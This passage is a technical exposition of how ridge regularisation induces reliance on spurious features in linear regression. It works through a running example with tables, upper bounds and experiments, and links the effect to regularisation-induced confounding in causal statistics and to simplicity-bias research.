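Bombari and Mondelli assume normally distributed inputs with mean zero, and a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They also assume that Σ is well-conditioned, meaning that its eigenvalues stay between two fixed positive numbers as the dimension grows. The running example meets this condition, with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. Photographs generally do not, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so the variance of their difference is close to zero.

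According to the theorem, the probability that C differs from the formula's value by t or more is at most c·d·exp(−dt⁴/c), where d is the number of core inputs and c is an unspecified constant. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Even if c were 1, the bound would be uninformative for errors of 0.1 until d reached about 117,000. The real deviations are probably much smaller, since under the Gaussian sequence model C has a standard deviation of about 0.006 in the running example at λ = 0.48.

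Bombari and Mondelli say that they assume normal data for simplicity and could relax this to sub-Gaussian data, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. Han and Xu have a version of their theorem for such data, but it is weaker. It requires the inputs to be linear mixtures of independent variables, its error probability falls only as a power of the dimension, and it covers most true weight vectors, measured by volume within the unit ball, instead of all of them. Weight vectors with a zero for every spurious input have zero volume in that ball, so the volume guarantee alone cannot show that the theorem covers them. Someone applying it to spurious features would have to check Han and Xu's explicit conditions on the weight vector.

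### The running example

In the running example, each core input interacts only with its own partner, so the formula reduces to a problem with two weights. Write a and b for the average weights on x and s, as multiples of the true core weights. They solve

(1 + τ)a + rb = 1

ra + (1 + τ)b = r

These are the same equations as for inputs that all carry measurement noise of variance τ. Their solution gives b = τr/((1 + τ)² − r²), and since C = rb,

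C = τr² / ((1 + τ)² − r²)

Setting the derivative of C with respect to τ to zero shows that C is largest at τ = √(1 − r²), where it equals (1 − √(1 − r²))/2. For r = 0.8, C reaches its maximum of 0.2 at τ = 0.6.

To find the corresponding λ, put the eigenvalues into the equation for τ. There are 400 eigenvalues of 1.8 and 400 of 0.2, so the effective degrees of freedom are

400 × (1.8/2.4 + 0.2/0.8) = 400 × (0.75 + 0.25) = 400

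The penalty reduces the effective number of weights from 800 to 400. Dividing 400 by the 2,000 examples gives 0.2, so λ = 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48.

| λ | τ | Average weight on x | Average weight on s | Weight on s relative to x | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
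| 1 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 0.084 | 0.065 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100.4 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.006 |

At the peak, the core weight has shrunk to 0.5, half its true value, and the weight on s is 0.25. The specimen model from earlier also had a weight of 0.25 on s and a C of 0.2, but its core weight was 0.8. No ridge penalty produces that combination, because a penalty heavy enough to put 0.25 on s also shrinks the core weight to 0.5.

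The height of the peak depends only on the correlation. It is 0.07 at r = 0.5 and 0.34 at r = 0.95, and it approaches 0.5 as the two inputs become identical.

The number of examples changes the peak's location but not its height. The peak moves to λ = 0.36 with 1,000 examples and to λ = 0.6 with unlimited data. Collecting more data at a fixed λ therefore does little to reduce C, which would still be 0.198 at λ = 0.48 with unlimited data.

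But this depends on how the penalty is written. Here λ is set against the *average* squared error. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows*, like much of the literature, sets it against the *sum* of squared errors. In those units, the peak for 2,000 examples is at 960. If the penalty stays at 960 and the number of examples rises to 20,000, the penalty's weight relative to the data falls tenfold and C drops to 0.07. So whether more data cures the reliance depends partly on whether the penalty grows with the data.

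### Why C vanishes at both ends

Along each eigenvector of Σ, ridge regression multiplies the true weight by e/(e + τ), where e is the eigenvalue. It shrinks the weight less along directions in which the data vary a lot, because errors in the weight there would increase the prediction error more.

For one pair of inputs, the true weights (1, 0) on x and s are the sum of (½, ½), which weights the inputs' sum, and (½, −½), which weights their difference. The ½ and −½ on s cancel. At τ = 0.6, the ridge penalty keeps 75% of the piece along the sum, where the variance is 1.8, but only 25% of the piece along the difference, where the variance is 0.2. The weights on s then no longer fully cancel, which leaves a weight of ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 on s and ½ × (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5 on x.

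The reliance on s comes from unequal shrinkage. When λ is close to zero, the penalty keeps nearly all of both pieces, they cancel on s, and the model recovers the true weights. (This requires more examples than inputs, since otherwise τ does not go to zero with λ.) When λ is very large, the penalty removes nearly all of both pieces, so little weight remains on any input. C is largest at τ = √(1 − r²), the geometric mean of the eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r, where the penalty removes most of the difference but not most of the sum.

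C is zero at both ends of the range of λ, but the models there are very different. Near λ = 0, the model ignores s. At a very large λ, its outputs are close to zero but depend heavily on s. The ratio of the weight on s to the weight on x keeps rising with λ, even past the peak in C, and levels off at 0.8. In this sense a heavier penalty always makes the model rely more on the spurious feature, and C falls past its peak only because the outputs shrink. Raising λ from 0.48 to 10 to reduce C would make the model rely more on the background relative to the boat.

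The limit of 0.8 follows from the formula for the weights. When τ is much larger than every eigenvalue, (Σ + τI)⁻¹ is nearly I/τ, and the weights are nearly proportional to Σθ*, the covariance of each input with the label. Each spurious input has 0.8 times its partner's covariance with the label, so it gets 0.8 times its partner's weight. Under a heavy penalty, each input's weight depends almost entirely on how well that input predicts the label by itself, so the water gets weight because it is good evidence for a boat when considered alone.

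### Less weight on s, but a higher C

Ridge reduced reliance on s in linear probes, which seems to conflict with the conclusion that ridge creates it. *Pretty Linear Liars* explains the reduction with the same algebra. Least squares divides by the variance along each direction, and ridge adds a constant to that variance, so the weight on a direction with very little variance shrinks towards zero instead of becoming very large. The paper also notes that under a very large penalty the probe points along the covariance with the target, and offers this as evidence that ridge does not simply favour whatever varies most.

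Both conclusions are right, because they concern different kinds of weight. Ridge suppresses the weight that comes from chance covariances. A spurious feature, as defined here, has a real covariance with the label, so a penalty that moves the weights towards that covariance also moves them towards s.

In the running example, the random weights on s add a variance of 0.23 to the predictions under least squares, and the systematic part is zero. At λ = 0.48, the random part falls to 0.026 and the systematic part rises to 0.25², or 0.0625, for a total of about 0.09, less than half the original. Swapping the background therefore changes the predictions less with the penalty than without it, even though C rises from 0 to 0.2.

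With more data, the random part shrinks toward zero, but the systematic part remains if τ stays at 0.6. The comparison therefore reverses at about 4,600 examples, beyond which the ridge model has more total weight on s than least squares does. So the claim that a penalty creates reliance is safest when it refers to weight that lines up with the label, or when data are plentiful.

### C against λ in experiments

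Bombari and Mondelli measured C on two datasets for penalties from about 0.01 to 100, with 1,000 and with 2,000 training examples. The first dataset is normally distributed, with 400 core and 400 spurious inputs. The second is binary Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in red or blue, in which the digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one. They give the strength of the link between colour and digit as √(1 − α²) = 0.25. If α is the correlation, as it is elsewhere in the paper, it is about 0.97, so colour almost determines the digit.

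On both datasets, C was close to zero at small penalties, rose as λ grew, and eventually fell back towards zero. It stopped rising when λ was roughly 1 on the normally distributed data and roughly 10 on Color-MNIST. Around λ = 0.1, the loss on ordinary test data was still falling while C rose.

The peaks lie at different penalties, which is consistent with the theory because it locates the peak relative to the eigenvalues of Σ. Multiplying every input by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100 and moves the peak to a λ 100 times as large. A change of colour alters many pixels at once, so the variance along that direction is probably far above 1, which would push the peak towards larger penalties.

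The normally distributed data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they mainly show that the predicted shape already appears at a few hundred inputs, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Color-MNIST is more informative because the curve has the same shape even though the pixels are not normally distributed and the label is a class rather than a linear function of the inputs plus noise. But the dataset is easy, with only two classes and an extreme correlation, so it does not show how large the effect would be on ordinary photographs.

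### The same bias in causal statistics

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects had already met this problem, which Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) called regularisation-induced confounding in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*. They consider an outcome that depends on a treatment and on many control variables, some of which also influence who gets the treatment. Including the controls in the regression separates their effects from the treatment's. With many controls and limited data, however, the estimates are imprecise, so an analyst may want to shrink the controls' coefficients while leaving the treatment's coefficient unpenalised.

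Shrinking the control coefficients undoes part of the adjustment. Least squares makes the treatment uncorrelated with the residuals, but a shrunken regression does not. The part of the outcome that the controls no longer explain is still correlated with the treatment, so the treatment's coefficient grows to fit it. Hahn and colleagues explain that overstating one treatment coefficient while weakening many control coefficients fits the data almost as well and incurs a smaller penalty, much as in the case of the boat and the water.

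The correspondence is close. The controls play the part of the core feature, the treatment plays the part of the spurious feature, and a spurious feature is a treatment whose true effect is zero. For a ridge penalty on the controls, Hahn and colleagues derive the bias exactly. In their notation, z is the treatment, X the matrix of controls, β the controls' true effects, and X̂ the part of the controls that a regression on the treatment predicts. The estimate exceeds the truth on average by

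(zᵀz)⁻¹zᵀX (I + Xᵀ(X − X̂))⁻¹ β

(The paper prints this with a minus sign, but the estimate minus the truth is positive when the controls raise both treatment and outcome.) The treatment's true effect does not appear in the formula, so the spurious addition is the same whether or not the treatment works. The addition grows with the correlation between treatment and controls.

Unlike in ordinary ridge regression, the treatment's coefficient is not penalised. For a single pair of inputs with unlimited data, penalising only the core input gives s a weight of rλ/(1 + λ − r²), the same weight that s receives when the core input has measurement noise of variance λ. With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.48, the weight is 0.46 and C is 0.37, against about 0.25 and 0.20 when the penalty applies to both inputs. As λ grows, C rises towards 0.64, the value for a regression that omits the core input. Under an equal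 penalty, C falls at large λ only because the penalty eventually shrinks the weight on s as well.

In one simulation by Hahn and colleagues, the outcome depended on a treatment and two controls, each with a true effect of 0.1, and the treatment had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the controls. They added 49 irrelevant variables and generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each. Shrinking only the controls inflated the estimated treatment effect by 0.048 on average, nearly half its true size, while least squares was off by 0.001. Dividing 0.048 by the correlation of 0.7 implies that shrinkage removed about two-thirds of the correlated control's effect.

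The uncertainty intervals were also misleading. Nominal 95% intervals from the shrunken regression contained the true effect only 35% of the time and were less than half as long as those from least squares. In another simulation with 14 relevant controls, the average overestimate was 0.082, and the intervals contained the true effect 60% of the time. These simulations used a penalty that shrinks small coefficients much more than large ones, but Hahn and colleagues report that ridge penalties led to the same basic conclusions.

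Their remedy is to model the treatment as well. One equation predicts the treatment from the controls, and the outcome equation uses only the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. That remainder is nearly uncorrelated with the controls, so its coefficient absorbs little of their effect when the penalty shrinks their coefficients. In the simulation with two relevant controls, this reduced the average error to 0.002. However, the analyst has to know which input is the treatment, and someone fitting a model to photographs usually has no list of which inputs belong to the background.

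According to *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017), the bias is worst when confounding is strong and the treatment effect is modest, so that the controls largely determine the outcome. A spurious feature is the extreme case, since its effect is zero. The paper also notes that a penalty improves the average estimate by accepting some bias, so bias alone is no objection to it. The problem is that the bias falls on the one coefficient the analyst cares about.

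*Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) simulates controls that strongly predict who gets the treatment but only weakly predict the outcome. A method that shrinks aggressively is likely to discard these controls, which can bias the estimated treatment effect even when the model is otherwise correct.

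## Which spurious features draw the most weight?

In the running example every input has the same variance, so only the correlation between x and s determines how high C can go. Real backgrounds also differ in how they vary. Open water is nearly uniform in colour, while a harbour full of masts and cranes varies in hundreds of unrelated ways. Bombari and Mondelli focus on how nearly the core feature determines the spurious feature and how far the spurious feature's variance is concentrated in a few directions. Closer dependence on the core feature raises C, as expected. Concentrating the variance raises C only if the covariance with the core feature grows along with the variance, and their experiments don't separate these two changes.

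### What is left of s once x is known

The leftover covariance S measures the first property. It is the covariance matrix of the errors left after predicting each spurious input from the core inputs with the best linear formula.

The smallest eigenvalue of S, written λmin(S), is the variance left in the combination of spurious inputs that the core feature x determines most closely. If it is zero, x determines that combination exactly. In the running example, the variance left is 0.36 in every direction. If just one of the 400 pairs had a correlation of 0.99, λmin(S) would drop to 0.02, even with the other 399 pairs unchanged.

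λmin(S) is never below the smallest eigenvalue of the full covariance Σ, which is 0.2 here. The assumption behind the formula for C, that the eigenvalues of Σ stay away from zero, therefore rules out a background that the foreground determines exactly.

### A simple feature as a high-variance direction

The largest eigenvalue of Σss, written λmax(Σss), is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the spurious inputs can have when the squared weights sum to 1. For 400 background pixels that each have variance 1, every eigenvalue is 1 if the pixels vary independently. If they all brighten and darken together by the same amount, one eigenvalue is 400 and the rest are zero, so a single number describes the whole background. Bombari and Mondelli propose defining a *simple* spurious feature as one with a large λmax(Σss). By this definition, open water is simple and the harbour is much less simple.

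Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use a similar definition but apply it to the fitted model. They divide the variance of a linear model's output by the sum of its squared weights, a ratio known as the Rayleigh quotient, and call the model simpler when the ratio is higher. For one pair in the running example, the ratio is 1 for the true weights of 1 and 0, and 1.64 for the ridge weights at the peak of C, which are 0.5 and 0.25. The highest possible ratio is 1.8. By this measure the ridge model is simpler than the true model, although s on its own is no simpler than x.

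The largest eigenvalue depends on both the concentration of the variance and its scale. Doubling the contrast of every background pixel quadruples λmax(Σss) without making the background more uniform. Dividing by the total variance of s would correct for scale, but the effect of a ridge penalty also depends on scale, so the undivided eigenvalue is more useful for predicting C.

### Three upper bounds on C

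Proposition 5.1 of Bombari and Mondelli bounds C from above using these two eigenvalues. Bounds of this kind are easiest to see for a single pair, with a core input of variance 1, a spurious input of variance q, and a leftover variance S. Solving for the average ridge weights as before gives

C = (q − S) / (1 + q + τ + S/τ)

The numerator q − S is the variance in s that x accounts for, and it equals the squared covariance between x and s. For a fixed effective penalty τ, C rises with q and falls with S when the other is held fixed.

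With many inputs, let D = λmax(Σss) − λmin(S). If the core inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and θx* has length 1, as in the running example, the general formula for C implies three bounds:

- |C| ≤ τD / λmin(S)
- |C| ≤ D / τ
- |C| ≤ ½√D

The first bound matters when the penalty is light. It goes to zero with τ, and it is lower when x accounts for less of s, because the data then clearly determine how to divide the weight between x and s. At λ = 0.01 in the running example, the bound is 0.029 and C is 0.026.

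The second bound is the tighter one when the penalty is heavy. This bound falls as τ grows because the penalty shrinks all the weights. At λ = 10, the bound is 0.062 and the actual value is 0.052.

The third bound holds for any penalty. C must be small if x accounts for little variance in every direction of s. This bound is looser. In the running example it is 0.4, while C peaks at 0.2.

An upper bound can't show that a simple feature *will* attract reliance. Suppose the label depends only on the first core input, and the variance of the second spurious input rises from 1 to 4. Then λmax(Σss) quadruples, but C stays at 0.2 because the second pair is unrelated to the label. The eigenvalues describe the worst case over all labels, whereas C depends on the directions of s that covary with the given label.

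### Experiments on each eigenvalue

Bombari and Mondelli used normally distributed data with 400 core inputs and 2,000 training examples, in which the label depended on the first core input. They set S to β times the identity matrix, so that β was its smallest eigenvalue. C rose as they increased λmax(Σss) with S fixed, and fell as they increased β.

Their test on photographs used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour images. They trained on 10,000 images of boats and trucks, treating the central 22 × 22 square as the core feature and the surrounding frame, which contains 540 of the 1,024 pixels, as the spurious feature. C fell as they added more random noise to the frame.

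The photographs support the role of S better than they support the role of simplicity. Independent noise leaves the covariance between frame and centre unchanged, so it adds its full variance to every eigenvalue of S, and also to every eigenvalue of Σss. λmax(Σss) therefore goes *up* while C goes down. (Rescaling the noisy pixels to their old variance would lower λmax(Σss), but it would lower the correlation with the centre too.)

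The frame is also an imperfect spurious feature. A long boat extends past the central square, so the frame can hold information about the label that the centre lacks. Noise destroys some of that information, which would lower C even in a model that used the frame only for that information.

### Does more variance by itself mean more reliance?

The experiment with normally distributed data has a different confound. If S stays fixed while the variance of s grows, x must account for all of the added variance, so the correlation between x and s also rises. The single-pair formula can separate the two effects. In the table, the variance of s rises from 1 to 4 in three ways, with τ held at 0.6.

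| Variance of s | What stays fixed | Correlation with x | Leftover variance S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | S | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 4 | Correlation | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Covariance | 0.40 | 3.36 | 0.06 |

With S fixed, as in the experiment, C nearly triples. With the correlation fixed it rises to 0.32, less than a third of that increase, so most of the effect in this example comes from the higher correlation. But some of it does come from variance. (Holding λ at 0.48 for all 400 pairs, which moves τ slightly, also gives 0.32.)

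The last row shows the effect of independent noise, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The spurious input has four times its original variance, but C has dropped by more than two thirds. Higher variance therefore increases reliance on a feature if the extra variance is as informative about x as the original variance was, but not as a general rule.

A small S does not guarantee a large C either. In the row with fixed correlation, S is four times its starting value and C is higher. S has the units of s squared, so it can be small because x nearly determines s or only because s hardly varies.

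At a fixed correlation, increasing the variance of s raises C because the model can use s with a smaller ridge penalty. An input with twice the standard deviation needs half the weight to move the prediction by the same amount, which cuts the penalty to a quarter. Holstege and colleagues derive the general version by rewriting the model in coordinates where every direction of the data has variance 1. The ridge penalty then becomes a sum in which each squared coefficient is divided by the eigenvalue of its direction, so high-variance directions are penalized less. They study logistic regression, but the change of coordinates doesn't involve the loss function, so it also applies to squared error.

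As the variance of s grows without limit, with the correlation fixed at 0.8, C approaches 0.4 at τ = 0.6. A regression with unlimited data that applies the same penalty to x but none to s gives the same value. A background with very high variance is therefore effectively unpenalised, like the treatment in a regression that shrinks only the controls.

As the penalty τ grows, the model shifts from relying mostly on backgrounds that the foreground nearly determines to favouring backgrounds that vary a lot. When τ is very small, C is close to τr²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so it barely depends on the variance of s. At τ = 0.01, C is 0.017 whether that variance is 1 or 4. When τ is very large, C is close to the squared covariance divided by τ, so at a fixed correlation it grows in proportion to the variance. At τ = 10, quadrupling the variance raises C from 0.05 to 0.17.

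### Many pixels acting as one

The variance of a single background pixel rarely increases on its own, but there are often many background pixels. Four identical pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the core input, are equivalent to one pixel with variance 4, because the model can spread the weight over them and reduce the sum of squared weights. C is then 0.32, as in the table.

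C is higher still if the four pixels are not identical. If each has the same correlation of 0.8 with the core input but its own independent leftover variance of 0.36, their average has a correlation of 0.94 with the core input, because the separate leftovers partly cancel, and C rises to 0.50. S stays at 0.36 times the identity while λmax(Σss) climbs to 2.92, the same pattern as in Bombari and Mondelli's experiment. Their design can therefore naturally be read as a background in which more and more pixels carry the same signal, each with some noise of its own, so that concentrated variance and a strong link to the foreground occur together.

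### A smaller weight can mean more reliance

In the row with fixed correlation, the weight on s falls from 0.25 to 0.20, while C rises from 0.20 to 0.32. The weight is smaller because the input is larger, but the prediction depends on their product, which grows.

The same distinction helps explain a puzzling result in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), which studies linear networks on clustered data. The direction towards a cluster's centre has a larger eigenvalue if the cluster holds more of the data or lies further from the origin. More data in the cluster also raises the final weight on that direction, but greater distance can eventually lower it. Lim and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation on using eigenvalues to judge a shortcut's influence after training.

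In this model, a larger eigenvalue goes with a larger contribution to the output at a cluster's centre, even though it does not always go with a larger weight. Let π be the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin, and V the average variance within clusters. If the centres are perpendicular to each other, their formula gives the weight along the centre's direction a magnitude of πm/(V + πm²). An example at the centre has a value of m along that direction, so the direction contributes πm²/(V + πm²) to the output, which rises with m.

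### Older meanings of "simple"

The idea that models prefer simple features is older than the definition by eigenvalues, and "simple" has meant several things. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary. The boundary needs one piece if a single threshold on the input separates the two classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the input.

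One experiment used data with 50 inputs, each sufficient to classify every example correctly. A single threshold separated the classes on one input, while the classes alternated in bands on the other 49. Replacing some inputs with independent draws and keeping the rest showed that the trained networks relied entirely on the single-threshold input, even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the banded inputs were still perfect.

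This definition cannot rank features in linear regression, where every feature has one piece. The eigenvalue definition can, but it would treat a banded input and a one-piece input the same if they had equal variance. The right choice depends on which features are hard for the model to compute, so Bombari and Mondelli compare their eigenvalue definition to the model-dependent one in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023). Morwani and colleagues had complained that earlier work lacked a rigorous definition of a feature and so could demonstrate simplicity bias only on semi-synthetic datasets.

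*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a concept closer to the eigenvalue definition. It separates a feature's *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it, from how well it predicts the label. The paper makes a feature more available in two ways. The first is to amplify it by copying it or increasing its range, both of which raise its variance. The second is to leave it untransformed while passing the competing feature through layers of nonlinear transformations, which is closer to what Shah and colleagues meant.

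Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased towards the more available feature, while networks with a nonlinear hidden layer preferred it. The penalty probably explains why ridge regression, which is also linear, does respond to amplification. Unpenalised least squares makes the same predictions however one rescales the inputs, and with 3,200 examples and only two underlying features, the data determine a linear model's weights well.

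They also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but the result is weaker than it seems. The proof assumes very little variation within each class, in which case the network's limiting kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two inputs) has a single nonzero eigenvalue. They test for bias by rescaling a feature and checking whether the *shape* of the learned function changes. With one eigenvalue, only its size can change, so the test finds no bias. But the function weights each underlying feature by its amplification squared, so if two equally predictive features point to different classes for an example, the prediction follows the more amplified one.

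Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe a model. Their ideal learner minimises that number plus the bits needed to encode the training labels given the model. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with the data, so the preferred feature can change as data accumulate. Suppose that a model of the background takes 100 bits and wastes half a bit per label, while a model of the boat takes 1,100 bits and wastes a tenth. The learner uses the background up to 2,500 examples and the boat after that. (These figures are invented.)

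A ridge penalty behaves similarly if it is added to the sum of squared errors. The eigenvalue definition predicts no such switch, because the covariance of s does not depend on the number of photographs. Marty and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark, and found that neural networks switched between features in the order predicted from compression. More data did not always help, because with enough examples the ideal learner also picks up complicated cues that are specific to the training environments and may fail elsewhere.

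Even for a fixed dataset, how much a network relies on a feature depends on the training method as well as the feature's strength. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the label. They compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a training method that equalises the size of its updates across directions. Gradient descent was more accurate on digits without the pixel when the pixel used in training was faint, but Muon was more accurate when it was bright. Brightening the pixel raises its variance without changing its correlation with the label, so this is close to the fixed-correlation test, and the extra variance hurt gradient descent, which favours strong directions.

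## Does the best fit require some reliance?

When ridge regression is fit on x and s together from limited, noisy data, the penalty that gives the best predictions usually leaves some weight on s. A regression on x alone can predict better without relying on s, but fitting it requires knowing which inputs are core.

### The loss on ordinary data

A penalty introduces a systematic error by shrinking the weights away from their true values, and reduces the random error that comes from fitting noise. Proposition 5.2 of Bombari and Mondelli gives the resulting in-distribution loss, label noise included:

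L = (σ² + B) / (1 − df₂/n)

B = τ² θ*ᵀ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ θ*

B is the systematic error, and df₂ is the sum of (e/(e + τ))² over the eigenvalues e of Σ. This sum is the effective degrees of freedom with each term squared.

The denominator follows from Han and Xu's simplified problem, in which the noise in each coordinate has variance L/n. After shrinkage, this noise adds L × df₂/n to the loss. So L = σ² + B + L × df₂/n, and solving for L gives the formula. L appears on both sides because errors in the weights make the predictions worse, and worse predictions correspond to noisier weights.

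Without a penalty, B is zero and df₂ is the number of inputs. In the running example, the loss is then 0.25/(1 − 800/2000) = 0.417, which is 0.167 above the label noise.

### Why the loss bottoms out while C is rising

Proposition 5.3 compares this loss with C as the penalty grows. The proof has three steps and can use τ throughout because τ always increases with λ.

Some penalty is better than none whenever examples outnumber inputs and the labels are noisy. Near τ = 0, the systematic error grows like τ² while the random error falls in proportion to τ, so a very light penalty removes more error than it adds.

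C starts at zero and rises at least until τ reaches √λmin(S), if Σxx = I. In the running example, √λmin(S) = √0.36 = 0.6, which is exactly where C peaks.

The last step shows that, with enough data, the loss is rising once τ exceeds λmin(Σ), the smallest eigenvalue of the full covariance. That eigenvalue is at most λmin(S), which is at most √λmin(S) because the inputs have an average variance of 1. The loss therefore reaches its minimum before C can start to fall, and C is positive at that minimum if s covaries with the label.

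"Enough data" means that the number of inputs divided by the number of examples is at most

(λmin(Σ)/4) × min( 1, (2λmax(Σ)/σ²) / (λmax(Σ)/λmin(Σ) + 1)² )

This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the running example, it limits the ratio to 0.0072, which would take about 111,000 examples. The actual ratio is 0.4, and the conclusion still holds, with the best penalty at λ = 0.10 and the peak of C at 0.48. With this much label noise, the conclusion holds here for any number of examples above 800.

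Some limit on the noise is necessary, though. With 2,000 examples, the best penalty in the running example is 0.4σ², as explained below. If the noise variance σ² exceeds 1.2, which is more than the signal variance, the best penalty is above 0.48, where C decreases as the penalty grows.

Bombari and Mondelli point out that standard datasets have many more examples than inputs, with 60,000 examples and about 2,000 inputs for coloured MNIST digits, and 50,000 examples and about 3,000 inputs for CIFAR-10. But at those sizes the condition also requires a smallest eigenvalue of at least 0.13 for coloured MNIST and 0.24 for CIFAR-10, where the average eigenvalue is 1. Photographs almost certainly don't meet this requirement, because neighbouring pixels are so similar. The Color-MNIST experiment, where the loss fell while C rose, therefore supports the trade-off on images better than the proposition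 does.

The result also requires Σxx = I, because without it C can be negative. For example, suppose two uncorrelated core inputs have variances 4 and 0.25 and true weights 1 and −1, and one spurious input has variance 1 and covariances of 0.8 and 0.3 with them. The spurious input has a positive covariance with the label, but at τ = 0.1 its average weight is −0.10 and C is −0.05. This happens because the penalty shrinks the weight of the low-variance core input most, and the spurious input partly replaces that negative weight.

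### The same penalty is best after the correlation breaks

In the running example, the penalty that is best on ordinary data also helps when x and s become independent, even though a higher C raises the lower bound on out-of-distribution loss.

| λ | C | Excess loss, x and s correlated | Part from random error | Excess loss, x and s independent | Part from random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
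| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.245 | 0.156 |
| 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.052 | 0.364 | 0.052 |

Of all ridge penalties, λ = 0.10 has the lowest loss in both settings. Compared with no penalty, it cuts the random error on independent draws by 0.31 and adds a systematic error of 0.09. Only a third of that systematic error comes from the average weight on s, and the rest comes from core weights that are too small.

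The penalty removes so much random error because it shrinks the weights most along the differences between core inputs and their partners, where label noise causes the largest errors.

Even at λ = 0.48, where C is largest, the out-of-distribution loss is lower than with no penalty. Choosing the penalty with the smallest C would mean choosing λ = 0, which gives the worst model of the three.

### Ridge as hedging

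The two best penalties coincide because of what ridge regression assumes about the weights. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) explain in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* that ridge gives the most probable weights for a Bayesian whose prior, the distribution describing beliefs about the weights before seeing the data, is normal with the same variance for every weight. A heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower prior.

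Suppose that each of the 800 weights has a prior variance of 1/800, so that their expected total squared size is 1, as in the running example. The Bayesian estimate is then ridge regression with

λ = σ² × (number of inputs)/n = 0.25 × 800/2000 = 0.10

This prior treats x and s alike. It doesn't specify that only one of two correlated inputs matters when both predict the label. The 2,000 noisy examples favour the core input but don't identify it with certainty, so the estimate relies partly on s, with an average weight of 0.75 on the core input and 0.17 on its partner. If the true weight had been on the partner, the same method would have put 0.75 there and 0.17 on the core input.

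The average of the posterior (the prior updated on the data) has the smallest expected squared error for any new input. It therefore stays the best estimate when x and s become independent, as long as the true weights don't change. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove a version of this for ridge regression. If the true weights are random and uncorrelated with equal variances, the best penalty is the ratio of inputs to examples divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the covariance of the new data. Cross-validation on ordinary data could then find the right penalty for the shifted data too.

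In the running example, every spurious weight is exactly zero, so the true weights are not random. But half of their squared length lies along the sums of the pairs and half along the differences, as it does on average under the prior. The losses therefore equal their averages under the prior, and the result applies.

The need for hedging shrinks as data accumulate, if the penalty is retuned for each sample size. With 1,000 examples, the best penalty is 0.20 and C is 0.19. With 20,000 examples, they drop to 0.01 and 0.017. Noisier labels increase the need for hedging because they raise the best penalty.

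### Does the spurious feature help prediction?

Bombari and Mondelli conclude that relying on s can reduce the loss on ordinary data, because s is correlated with the label. Their evidence is a comparison, with λ fixed at 1, in which the changes to s that raised C also lowered the in-distribution loss. But every model in the comparison includes s, so the comparison does not show that including s is better than leaving it out.

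In the running example, least squares on x alone has an excess loss of 0.25 × 400/1599, or about 0.063. This figure is the same whether or not x and s are correlated, because the model never uses s. Ridge regression with both features has a much higher excess loss, at best 0.108 on ordinary data and 0.245 on independent draws.

| Penalty | x alone, either setting | x and s, correlated | x and s, independent |
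|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.167 | 0.463 |
| Best for each model | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.245 |
| λ = 1 | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.474 |

At λ = 1, including s does reduce the loss on ordinary data, from 0.300 to 0.253. The penalty is so heavy that it shrinks the core weights in the model on x alone to less than half their true values, and s supplies some of the missing signal at little extra penalty. This benefit begins at a λ of about 0.5, five times the best penalty for the two features together. If x and s become independent, the benefit disappears and the model with s has a loss of 0.474.

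So s can compensate for a penalty that is too heavy, but in this setting it cannot improve on a well-tuned model of x. If the learner knows which inputs are core and has an equal-variance normal prior on their weights, the best estimate is ridge regression on x alone, here with λ = 0.05. Since s adds nothing about the label once x is known, no method that also uses s can have a lower expected loss. (If the measurement of x is noisy or incomplete, dropping s can hurt.)

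Whether the best fit *requires* reliance thus depends on what the learner knows. The gap between 0.108 and 0.058 is how much worse the fit is on ordinary data when the learner doesn't know which half of the inputs to ignore.

### When the best penalties differ

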